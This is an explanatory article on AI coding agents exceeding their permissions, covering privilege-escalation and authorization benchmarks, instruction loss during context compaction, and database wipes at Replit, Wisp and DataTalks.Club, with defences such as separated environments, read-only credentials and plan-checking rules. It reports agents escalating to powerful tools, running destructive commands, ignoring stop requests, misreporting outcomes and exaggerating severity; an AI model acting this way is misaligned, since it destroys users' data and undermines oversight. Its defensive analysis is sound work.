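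Failures made agents much more likely to escalate to a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 did so in 5 scenarios before any failure, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. The PocketOS deletion also began with an ordinary credential that didn't work. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had their highest escalation rates in scenarios where the powerful tool made a permanent change and a temporary one would have been enough, which is risky on shared systems.

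Every tool is sufficient for the task, so agents never need the extra power. But the results don't measure disobedience, because the standard prompt never tells the agent to avoid powerful tools. The tools are also simulated and return only prepared text, so nothing can break. Real systems offer many more tools, few of them interchangeable. Their tool descriptions may carry warnings, while Yang and colleagues deliberately left out words such as "dangerous". Ordinary tools in real systems also don't all fail on their first call. The percentages are useful for comparing models, but they don't predict how often an agent will overreach in real use.

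In October 2026, Simon Parkinson, one of the researchers behind elastic least privilege, led a repeat of the test on eight models. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) noticed that the test's main measure misses some needless escalation. An agent that tries each ordinary tool once and then turns to a powerful one doesn't count as over-privileged, even though a second call to any of the ordinary tools would have worked. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 5.7% on that measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 16.0% of scenarios. For Kimi K2.5, the two figures were 18.0% and 87.3%.

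### Instructions and training

The cheapest remedy is to ask. Yang and colleagues wrote a security instruction that tells the agent to prefer the tool with the fewest permissions, and to retry at the same level before escalating. They found that it helped, but less so as failures accumulated. Parkinson and colleagues measured a similar instruction on all eight models, including these five:

| Model | Powerful tool before trying every ordinary one: without → with instruction | Powerful tool at any point: without → with instruction |
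|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% → 29.8% | 70.4% → 71.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% → 9.9% | 77.2% → 53.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% → 3.9% | 87.3% → 69.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 1.5% | 16.0% → 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% → 0.7% | 7.9% → 2.0% |

The instruction roughly halved Qwen3-8B's rate on the original measure, but only because the model tried the ordinary tools first. It still went on to use a powerful tool just as often. The instruction had a more lasting effect on GPT-5.2. When Parkinson and colleagues also labelled each tool with its privilege level, GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool in 2.4% of scenarios, while Qwen3.5-397B still did so in 39.3%.

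Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates were low partly because it gave up. In most scenarios it tried each ordinary tool once, reported three failures and stopped, so it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. The security instruction raised this to 32.0%, presumably because the instruction advises retrying. On a shared cluster, an agent that stops and reports a problem is usually better than one that resorts to an administrator's override, but its user still has to finish the job.

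Yang and colleagues also tried to train the preference into three small Qwen models. They first trained the models on 1,994 worked examples in which an agent compares its tools' permissions and sticks to the ordinary ones. They then trained them on new scenarios using a reward. A model earned 1 point for finishing with ordinary tools alone, earned 0.3 for escalating only after trying all of them, and lost 1 point for escalating sooner, with small adjustments for length.

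Training cut Qwen3-8B's over-privileged use rate from 64.9% to 27.0%. Of the two smaller models, the one that reasons before it acts ended at 18.9% and the other at 39.7%. The models lost little general ability. Their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use mostly changed by less than two points, and the largest drop was from 79.4 to 76.1 on a tool-use test.

These are large improvements, but some of the gain may be specific to the benchmark. Although the training scenarios were new, they followed the same rule as the test, in which an ordinary tool always fails once and then works. A model could learn that retrying works without learning much about privilege, and real outages are less predictable.

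Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to reliably keep agents from using more privilege than a task needs. Yang and colleagues tested two models trained with AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. The training cut one model's score for harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but that model's over-privileged use rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's rate fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Refusing harmful requests and choosing the less privileged of two tools for a harmless task appear to be largely separate skills.

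### Doing more than the user authorized

An agent can also use an ordinary tool for something its user never authorized. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a test of this behavior. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task has a request, criteria for completing it, and one or more specific actions that the request doesn't authorize. Nothing in the test environment blocks those actions, and the agent can always finish the task without them.

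Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and program to 26.6% for the worst. In one run, the user asked for a sales target from the agent's workspace, but Gemini searched the home directory outside that workspace and read a private finance file.

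More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Agents that finished more tasks were no better at staying within bounds. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to more unauthorized actions than planted malicious instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%).

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from cases in which an agent had already gone too far, so the tasks contain known temptations, and the finding that agents overstep in a fifth of them does not carry over to everyday tasks. Many of the actions counted as overstepping were also harmless in themselves, such as reacting to the user's own pull request (a proposed code change). However, the benchmark counts only actions listed in advance, so an agent that overstepped in an unexpected way would pass.

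Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the field of the task. Agents may ask more often when a limit is obvious, so the difference doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach. Still, the simulated user refused any unauthorized action that an agent proposed, so asking gave the user a chance to correct the agent.

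### Summer Yue's inbox

An agent can follow an instruction for hours and then lose track of it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let OpenClaw, an open-source agent, work on her email. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent started deleting messages.

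Yue told the agent to stop several times from her phone, but it carried on. She ran to the computer it was working on and killed all the processes there, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session nears that limit, the agent's software compacts the conversation by replacing it with a summary. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she concluded that the summary had left out her instruction.

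Her explanation, that the agent lost her first instruction, is plausible but not certain. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post, quotes the agent as telling her afterwards that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. That reply is poor evidence against her explanation, because her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction. But losing the first instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages telling it to stop.

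*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in 100 sessions with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a message to continue that didn't approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30.

The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent still deleted emails in two of those 25. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Keeping the instruction in context helped a lot, but the agent sometimes disregarded it.

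Stronger models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) checked which of the users' requirements in 44 real programming sessions survived the next summary. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a summary keeps what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without knowing what it mustn't touch. It can often work out what it was building from its own files, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

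In a separate test with three rules against cheating, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries dropped an average of 0.51 rules and GPT-5.3-Codex's dropped an average of 2.73. The losses grew with each compaction because each new summary drew on an earlier one that was already incomplete.

Better software can reduce this problem. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy the user's standing instructions into a separate list, which the software attached to each summary. More than 90% of the instructions survived, compared with an average of 17% under the other methods they tested. This approach still relies on the agent to follow the instructions.

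### Would a better model be enough?

The best counterargument is that models are improving quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible task and checks whether it oversteps its limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, overstepped its limits 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the newer model is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as those that lose data.

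Kanchi found a similar improvement on simulated shared infrastructure. Two copies of a model each managed their own incident in a shared queue, or their own release on a shared build system. Each had written notice of what it was responsible for, but its permissions also let it interfere with the other's work. In the most tempting version of the incident test, the agents competed for reward and could see what they would gain by interfering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in 9 of 10 runs. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did, in 100 runs across all versions. (GPT-6 Astra also scored zero, but it returned no text on more than nine calls in ten, so its result means little.)

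This progress weakens any argument that relies on the worst-performing models in ToolPrivBench. That benchmark and its October repeat tested no models newer than the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. AuthorizationBench used newer models, but not GPT-6 Astra or the Claude 5.5 models, and none of these studies covers the strongest models available in December 2026.

A perfect score on one test is also weak evidence of how a model will do on another. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped least often of the four models in AuthorizationBench, at an average rate of about 15%, yet it overstepped in nearly half of OpenAI's cases. Even within AuthorizationBench, its rate ranged from 13.5% to 18.9% depending on which agent program it ran in.

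The number of tasks matters as well. Suppose an organization gives its agents 5,000 tasks a month, and that an agent takes a destructive unauthorized action in one task out of a thousand. The expected number of such actions is

5,000 × 0.001 = 5 a month.

If a model breaks a limit in 0.1% of tasks and runs 5,000 independent tasks a month, the chance of at least one violation that month is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. A model with a tenth of that violation rate would still have about a 39% chance.

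Small tests can't establish rates this low. Kanchi notes that a model with no violations in ten runs could still have a true rate of up to about 26%. Even if all 100 clean runs by the newer Claude models were pooled, they would rule out only rates above about 3%, and a 3% rate would mean 150 violations in 5,000 tasks. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs, and the result applies only to tasks like those tested.

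A well-behaved agent can also make honest mistakes. When the newer Claude models explained why they wouldn't interfere, they mentioned harm or fairness in about 88% of their explanations and whose work it was in only about 28%. Concern about harm protects a colleague's work only if the model realizes the work belongs to a colleague.

A well-behaved model therefore makes enforcement less urgent, but enforcement is still needed. Kanchi added a simple program that compared each action with the written assignments and refused any that touched the other agent's incident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had interfered in 27 of 40 runs without the program, which blocked all of its attempts once added. The design guaranteed that result, but the program also increased the number of runs in which both agents resolved their incidents from 16 to all 40. The check added no noticeable delay, but it needed an accurate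 record of who was responsible for what, which a busy team may not have.

The program couldn't stop an agent from exaggerating the severity of its own incident to jump the queue, which GLM-5 did twice in 40 runs. An agent in that job needs permission to change its incident's severity, and the program couldn't check whether a change was honest.

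## Separating development from production

Kanchi's program had to check every action because both agents worked on the same live system. Most programming doesn't need the live system. An agent can write and test code on a copy, where a mistaken deletion wastes a few minutes.

Development is fully separate from production when it holds different data, its credentials don't work in production, and work done there can change production only through a deliberate release. Railway's documentation comes close to this definition. It defines an environment as an isolated copy of a project's services, and environments share no variables or data "unless explicitly configured."

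Teams that create a separate copy of their data for staging can easily neglect to separate the credentials. If one administrator password opens both the staging and production databases, only the address in each command keeps an agent out of production, even when the databases are on different machines. A wrong address can then cause the harm that the copy was meant to prevent. PocketOS was in this position. If the agent's password worked only in staging, a command sent to production by mistake would fail.

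### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs code based on a user's description. The app's database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. By SaaStr's own account, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent ran queries that returned nothing, then ran commands that wiped the live data. It later wrote that it had "panicked," which is no better as evidence than the PocketOS agent's apology. The freeze was only text in a conversation, and SaaStr found that Replit offered no way to enforce one. Lemkin also hadn't realized that development and the live app shared a database.

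The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, wouldn't work. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. SaaStr calls the statement a lie, but it also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollbacks, so ignorance seems the simpler explanation. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said that rollbacks covered database changes. An agent that has just deleted a database is an unreliable source on whether it can be restored, and Lemkin told Fortune (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, that he would now challenge such a claim.

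The Stack also doubted that a project a few days old deserved the name "production," and noted that Lemkin hadn't published his exact prompts. Those are fair points about how much was at stake, but they don't change what went wrong. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible."

### How Replit separates them now

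Replit began giving apps separate development and production databases that same weekend. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the feature was in beta.

According to Replit's documentation, the agent can currently edit the development database but can't modify the production one. Code gets its database address from a variable called `DATABASE_URL`, which holds the development address in the agent's sessions and the production address in the published app. The same code can therefore run in both places, and the agent never needs the production address. If the agent has to look at live data, it usually reads a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date.

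Changes to the database's structure, such as new tables or columns, reach production only when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a temporary copy of production with the changes applied, and waits for approval before changing the production database.

With this arrangement, Lemkin's agent would have emptied a development database. SaaStr correctly complained that Replit still couldn't truly enforce a code freeze, but that matters much less now because the app's users don't see edits the agent makes during a freeze unless someone publishes them.

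Replit's restriction covers only the databases that Replit manages, though. Some users keep their app's live data with another provider and store that database's address and password in Replit's Secrets panel. The agent can check Secrets, so it could presumably write to such a database.

### A live database in place of a test one

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's personal website on 28 July 2026. The developer had connected the agent directly to the database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure unsupervised.

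The site used Prisma, a tool for managing databases from code. Developers change a database's structure through migrations, which are files of commands that run in order. Prisma versions before 8 work out what structure a series of migrations should produce by replaying them in a scratch database called the shadow database. Prisma wipes this database at the start of each run without asking, because it should contain nothing of value. Prisma can usually create the shadow database itself, but hosting companies often don't allow that, and then the user has to supply the address of one.

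Opus 5 ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure, and gave the live database's address as the shadow database, which Prisma wipes and rebuilds to make the comparison. Prisma dropped all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from an outdated folder of migrations. Antipov (2026) reports in a Russian news article, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, that the site lost its user records, its reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. The rebuilt tables were empty, and two were missing because the old migrations predated them. The agent immediately told the developer that it had destroyed the database, and the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

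All of this comes from one Reddit post, so the details are uncertain, but the mechanism is not in doubt. Prisma's *About the shadow database* warns against giving the main and shadow databases the same address because that "might delete all the data in your database." In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, Railway customer azarapersi reported losing a business's live database, which had no backup, to the same command. Railway said in an automated reply that it couldn't restore the data.

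News reports said that Opus 5 mistook the live database for a test one. It may instead have known which database it was using and misunderstood the command, as an agent did in an earlier wipe at Wisp, a company that makes blogging software. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* (2026) reconstructs that event from the log of a Claude Code session. The agent used a variable named `$PROD` to pass the same address as both the database to compare and the shadow database. Before running the command, it wrote, "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported that production was "completely healthy." A user who logged in 72 seconds after the command ran received a new account because the old one no longer existed.

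A read-only credential would have stopped the agent at Wisp. A clearer label on the production database or an instruction against destructive commands would not have helped, because the agent believed it was only reading.

Prisma has since removed this hazard. According to Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on the company's blog, Prisma 8 plans a migration by comparing two descriptions of the database, without connecting to one. It also marks each database with its current version and won't run a migration that starts from a different version. Madden says this stops a migration sent to the wrong database, but it does so only if the versions differ. Development and production often have the same version just after a release, so a migration meant for one would then pass the check on the other.

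### Credentials left within reach

Wisp's automated release process could run only two Prisma commands, both safe, but the agent didn't use that process. It was working in a temporary folder on a developer's machine that contained a `.env` file, a text file in which programs commonly keep settings and passwords. The file held owner-level production credentials left over from an old debugging session, and the agent's commands picked them up automatically. Without that file, the same command would have run against a local database and done no damage.

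Unlike the PocketOS agent, Wisp's agent didn't look for a credential, so training agents not to look for tokens wouldn't have prevented the loss. Madden cites a similar case in which a request about a single field ended with 87 dropped tables because the `.env` file pointed at production.

Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* (2026) recommends giving the agent a read-only database account and a fresh working folder for each session, with its own copy of the settings. It also recommends keeping administrators' credentials in a file outside that folder. The read-only account is the strongest of these measures because the database enforces it. The credentials file may be on the same machine as the working folder, and an agent that searched for it could find it.

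### One address or one file for two systems

Sometimes an agent has the right credentials for its own environment, but they connect to a shared resource. On Replit, users can fork an app, creating a new one from a copy. Under the platform's older database system, the fork also copied `DATABASE_URL`, so both apps and their published versions used one database. An agent told to clear out test data in the fork could have deleted the original app's customer records, even if neither owner had been careless. Replit scheduled the last of these shared databases to shut down on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after it started separating development from production.

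Alexey Grigorev created a similar link by choice. In February 2026 he was moving a new website to AWS, which already hosted his online course platform. As Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5–10 a month. He managed both through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a state file.

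Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and started creating everything again. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. He also copied his old Terraform folder to the new machine. When the agent unpacked it, the old state file, which listed the whole course platform, replaced the new one, which listed the duplicates. The agent then ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes whatever the state file lists. This removed the network, the servers and a database with two and a half years of students' work. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it a day later.

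The command named no target, so reading it could not have revealed the mistake. If the new website had been in a separate AWS account with its own credentials, the old state file would still have listed the course platform, but the agent would not have had permission to delete the platform.

### Damage that arrives with a release

Even when development and production are fully separated, changes must still have a way into production, and a destructive change can get through with everyone's approval. Suppose an agent renames the column `phone` to `mobile` in development. A tool that compares the two databases finds `phone` only in production and `mobile` only in development, which could mean that the agent renamed a column or that it deleted one and added another. Replit asks the user which it is, and publishing drops the data unless the user confirms the rename. Nobody would notice the loss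 in development, where the column might hold only a few invented numbers.

Changes that delete nothing can also do harm. Meiklejohn (2026), in *I Built a Social App in a Week with Claude Code*, describes a migration that changed the types of some columns in a running database on the day he invited most of his friends to the app. The migration corrupted the live timestamps because the types handle time zones differently.

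Separation still helps here because all the risky changes pass through one place at a known time, and someone can test them on a copy of the live data first.

### What separation costs

Judging by Grigorev's figure of $5–10, the extra expense is trivial for a small website. The larger problem is that a copy never quite matches the original. Railway can give each proposed code change its own environment, and Saraceno describes this environment on the company's blog as a full clone of staging with its own database. Yet markwitt1, in *railway environment new --copy does not duplicate volumes*, found that a command for copying an environment copied the services and their settings but not their disks, so a service that needed a disk crashed.

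Replit's publishing step doesn't carry over triggers, which are rules that a database runs automatically when data changes. An agent could build a trigger in development that records every price change and test it successfully, but the live app would keep no record. Because the app wouldn't crash, people might not notice that the records were missing.

Privacy restrictions can make test copies less realistic. The most realistic test data is a full copy of production, but that includes customers' names and addresses, which contracts or privacy law may forbid a company from spreading further. Engineers can substitute invented records, but these tend to lack the unusual cases found in real data, such as a customer with forty thousand bookings or a surname containing a line break. A read-only replica doesn't solve the privacy problem, because the agent can still read customers' records.

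Other faults depend on scale. *Codex CLI for Database Schema Migrations* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the example of `ALTER TABLE`, the command that changes a table's structure. On a large table it can take an exclusive lock, which makes every other user wait until it finishes. This can freeze an application in production, but the lock is too brief to notice on a test table with a thousand rows and no other users.

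Separation can also get in the way of legitimate work. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a post on Replit's forum, an experienced database user describes wanting to turn a text field into a fixed list of options. This required converting the live data at the same moment the code changed, and the user could find no way to do it. People in that position will be tempted to give the agent the production password.

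### When there is no cheap copy

The cost of copying production is a serious obstacle on a shared research cluster. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU per hour, a training run on 512 GPUs costs about $172,000 a week, and a full rehearsal would cost the same again. Copying a dataset may take hundreds of terabytes of storage. An operator could run a test copy of the scheduler, the program that decides which jobs run on which machines, but it would need its own machines and a realistic mix of users competing for them.

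Researchers can test a job on a small scale first, for example by running the same code for ten minutes on one GPU with a sample of the data. This catches misspelled file names and most crashes, but not a fault that appears only when hundreds of machines exchange results, or a disk that fills up on the third day.

The alternative is to let the agent work on the real cluster but separate the parts that it can change. An administrator might give Ana's agent, from the earlier example, this access:

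| Resource | The agent's access |
|---|---|
| Namespace `ana-agent` | Create and delete jobs, using at most 8 GPUs |
| Namespace `vision-lab`, shared by six researchers | List jobs |
| `/datasets` | Read |
| `/runs/ana`, Ana's own results | Read |
| `/runs/ana-agent` | Read and write |

The agent has its own namespace, so it can't delete a colleague's job by confusing two names. This setup is also simpler than the earlier policy because the administrator doesn't need a separate rule to check ownership labels. But a namespace divides permissions but not hardware, so the agent's jobs still compete with everyone else's for processors and network capacity. The 8-GPU limit keeps the agent from crowding out other users.

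A mount makes a storage system appear as an ordinary folder on a machine. If the mount is read-only, programs can open the files but can't change or delete them. The storage server should also enforce the read-only restriction, because an agent with administrator rights on its machine might be able to mount the same storage again with write access. The restriction causes little inconvenience for datasets, which researchers rarely edit. If the agent finds mislabelled images, it can write a list of corrections to its own folder for a person to apply.

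Databases allow something closer to a real copy. Vaughan describes copy-on-write branches, which the database company Neon offers. A new branch refers to the original's data instead of storing its own. When the agent changes something, the system saves the new version for the branch and leaves the original unchanged. If the agent changes five gigabytes in a branch of a two-terabyte database, the branch takes up only about five gigabytes of additional storage.

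A database branch lets an agent try a migration on the full data, which solves much of the problem of scale. But the branch has no other users, so the trial doesn't reveal how a lock would affect users of the main database. The branch also contains all the private records of the original. A key that can create and delete branches may also be able to delete the main database, so it's safer for a person or a separate program to create the branch and give the agent only that branch's password.

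Letting the agent write only to its own output folder protects results that took weeks to compute. Suppose Ana asks the agent to continue training from one of her checkpoints (a checkpoint is a saved state of a training run). The agent reads her file and saves new checkpoints in `/runs/ana-agent`. If it overwrites the wrong one, it loses only its own work. This duplicates some storage, and Ana has to move anything she wants to keep.

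None of this helps if she asks the agent to monitor her main training run overnight and restart it when it fails. The agent then needs permission to stop the real run, and it has no second run to practise on.

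## Dry runs and previews of destructive commands

An agent that has to work on a live system can first do a dry run, which reports what a command would change without making the change. There are several ways to do this, and each misses different things. Terraform calculates the report from its records, Kubernetes puts a request through its usual checks but doesn't save the result, and a database can actually run a command and then undo it.

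### Plans calculated from a record

Users of HashiCorp's Terraform write configuration files that describe the cloud resources they want. According to the company's manual page *terraform plan command*, `terraform plan` reads the current condition of the resources in the state file, compares it with the configuration, and lists the actions that would make the two match.

According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, Terraform creates resources that are in the configuration but not in the state file, and destroys those that are in the state file but not in the configuration. When a resource is in both but its settings differ, Terraform updates it in place if the cloud provider allows that, and otherwise destroys it and creates a new one.

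A Terraform plan can show deletions that nobody asked for, such as the replacement of a whole database because of one changed setting. It doesn't show what the database contains, so an empty database looks much the same as one with years of work in it. It also omits anything Terraform doesn't manage, such as another team's program that depends on the database.

Planning mostly requires read access, so a company can let an agent make plans without giving it a credential that can delete cloud resources. But if the agent has too little read access, its plans can be wrong. HashiCorp's support site describes plans that proposed creating existing resources because Terraform didn't have permission to read them.

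### Requests that the server checks but does not store

In Kubernetes, adding `dryRun=All` to a request turns it into a dry run. The server checks permissions, fills in default values, validates the result and applies any rules administrators have added. It returns the object it would have saved, but doesn't save it. On Ana's cluster, a dry run would apply the rule that checks ownership labels, so her agent would learn that it couldn't delete a colleague's job.

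This kind of preview doesn't show what happens after the server saves a change. A real deletion request marks the object with a deletion time, and other programs on the cluster then start to clean up. A dry run never sets that mark. An agent that previews the deletion of a namespace learns that the request would succeed, but doesn't get a list of the jobs inside.

According to Kubernetes's documentation, a dry run requires the same permission as the real request. An agent that previews a deletion must have permission to carry it out, and if it omits the dry-run option, the deletion goes ahead. The server also rejects a dry run if one of the checks it triggers would have side effects, so some commands can't be previewed.

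### Running a command and undoing it

A database transaction is a group of commands that the database either keeps or discards together. An agent can open one with `BEGIN`, run a `DELETE`, check the result, and then restore the rows with `ROLLBACK`. Because the database actually runs the `DELETE`, the agent can see the exact number of rows removed, any errors, and the effects of triggers inside the database. Other users may have to wait for the same rows until the agent ends the transaction.

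Some effects survive the rollback. *Re: Persistent changes in rolled-back transactions* (2022), an exchange on a PostgreSQL mailing list, mentions the counters that number new rows, files written to disk, and work done in a second database. Suppose deleting a customer's record fires a trigger that cancels the customer's subscription through a payment service. The rollback would restore the record but not the subscription.

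Databases differ in which commands they can roll back. PostgreSQL can restore a dropped table by rolling back the transaction. According to MySQL's manual, `DROP TABLE`, `DROP DATABASE` and `TRUNCATE TABLE` take effect permanently at once, so an agent that tried to preview one of them in a MySQL transaction would delete the data.

PostgreSQL has a similar trap. `EXPLAIN` describes how the database would carry out a statement, but `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` actually runs it. The manual advises users who don't want to affect their data to run the command inside a transaction and roll the transaction back. An agent could easily make the same mistake with `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` as the agent at Wisp, which wiped a database with a command it had described as a read-only check.

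### A plan to destroy fourteen resources

Suppose a user asks an agent to replace two test servers with newer models. The agent edits the configuration and deletes one file that looks unused. Terraform's plan ends with this line:

`Plan: 2 to add, 1 to change, 14 to destroy.`

The deleted file described twelve resources that the whole team uses, including a database. They are still in the state file but no longer in the configuration, so Terraform plans to destroy them.

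A short program can check the plan before anything happens. Terraform can export a saved plan in a format that programs can read, with the action for each resource. The program also needs a list, `agent_created`, of the identifiers of the resources that the agent has created. The rule is:

```
for each change in the saved plan:
    if it destroys or replaces a resource
       and the resource's ID is not in agent_created:
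        stop the whole plan
apply the saved plan
```

It would treat the plan as follows:

| Planned action | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Create a new test server | 2 | Allowed |
| Update a firewall setting | 1 | Allowed |
| Destroy an old test server that the agent created | 2 | Allowed |
| Destroy the team's database and other shared resources | 12 | Stops the plan |

The additions are harmless, but they must wait because they are in the same plan as the forbidden deletions. Terraform's `-target` option applies only part of a configuration, but HashiCorp recommends it only in exceptional circumstances. It is simpler for the agent to restore the missing file and plan again. The new plan would read "2 to add, 1 to change, 2 to destroy," and the program would apply it without human approval.

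The totals alone wouldn't be enough for this check. Terraform counts a replacement as one addition and one deletion, so "1 to add, 1 to destroy" could mean adding one server and deleting another, or replacing a database with an empty one.

The program that applies the plans should keep the list and hold the credential for making changes. If the agent could edit the list, it could add the team's database. If it had the credential, it could delete resources without a plan.

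Such a rule probably wouldn't interrupt work very often. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of proposed changes to infrastructure code on GitHub, flagged 8.5% of human proposals as destructive, compared with 1.6% of agent proposals that disclosed the agent's involvement and 4.5% of those that didn't. These figures are only a rough guide, because an edit that looks harmless can force a replacement, and some deletions would affect only the agent's own resources.

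### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Two errors in Terraform's record of what existed led Grigorev to lose the course platform of DataTalks.Club, the data-engineering community he founded. He gave further details in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

On the evening of 26 February, a Claude Code user was setting up a new website from a new laptop, where the state file was empty. The plan called for about a hundred new resources, though he had expected five or six. The preview exposed the problem, but he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission checks, and the agent was already applying the plan when he stopped it.

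Grigorev told the agent to show him a list before it deleted the duplicates Terraform had created. It began removing them one by one with AWS's command-line tool, then proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler method. He agreed because he hadn't noticed that the agent had unpacked his old Terraform folder and replaced the state file with the old one, which covered both development and production.

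A plan made at that moment would have listed the live database for destruction. `terraform destroy` normally prints such a plan and waits for the user to type "yes" before deleting anything. But Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, and HashiCorp's *Command: apply* explains that this option skips the confirmation. Terraform still prints the plan, so the list probably appeared on screen just before the deletions began.

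Grigorev might have missed the problem even if he had read the plan. The duplicates came from the same configuration files as the originals, so the plan would have listed both under the same names. Their AWS-assigned identifiers would have differed, but people rarely compare those by eye. The rule above compares them automatically and would have stopped the command.

Grigorev could see that AWS had made a backup at 2 a.m., but he couldn't open it. Around midnight he paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS replied within 40 minutes and restored the hidden copy the next day, and he used it to rebuild the database. One table held 1,943,200 answers from students.

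Grigorev then moved the state file to shared online storage, so that changing laptops can't leave Terraform with an empty record. He gave the new website a separate Terraform project, set up backups that don't depend on Terraform, and turned on deletion protection. The agent may still write a plan, but he reviews it and runs the commands himself. He kept everything in one AWS account because he considered separate accounts excessive for a one-person operation.

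### When the preview is out of date

A preview describes the system at one moment, and it may change before the command runs. If an agent runs `terraform plan` and then a plain `terraform apply`, Terraform calculates a second plan, which may differ from the first. The agent can avoid this by saving the first plan to a file and applying that file. According to HashiCorp's documentation, Terraform then performs only the changes listed in the saved plan.

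Terraform also checks whether a saved plan is still current. kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, includes an explanation of the check. Every state file has a lineage identifier, which Terraform sets when it creates the first version, and a serial number, which increases with each new version. The saved plan contains both, and Terraform rejects the plan unless both match the latest state file.

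This check would have helped Grigorev if the agent had saved a plan to destroy the duplicates before it unpacked the old folder. Terraform would then have found a different lineage and rejected the plan. A plan saved after the swap would have passed.

The check has a large gap, though, because Terraform compares two versions of its own record, the state file, as a reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* points out. Suppose a plan made at noon includes deleting an idle server, and a colleague starts using the server at 12:05. The state file hasn't changed, so Terraform will still accept the plan at 12:10 and delete the server. HashiCorp's hosted service discards a saved plan when the state changes, according to *modes and options*, but it wouldn't catch this either. The best remedy is to keep the time between planning and applying short.

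The record can also be wrong from the start. IBM's *v1.1.0/v1.1.1 Bug* describes a fault in two versions of Terraform that could empty the state file even though Terraform reported success. The next plan would be based on an empty record, as on Grigorev's new laptop. An agent can cause a milder version of this problem by using `-refresh=false`, which speeds up planning by not checking the real resources.

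### When the agent reads its own preview

A correct preview doesn't prevent damage if the agent misreads it or proceeds anyway. Grigorev's agent reported that it was about to create a hundred resources and went ahead. When he asked why so many, it correctly explained that Terraform had no record of the existing ones. The agent could interpret the plan but hadn't treated the result as a reason to stop.

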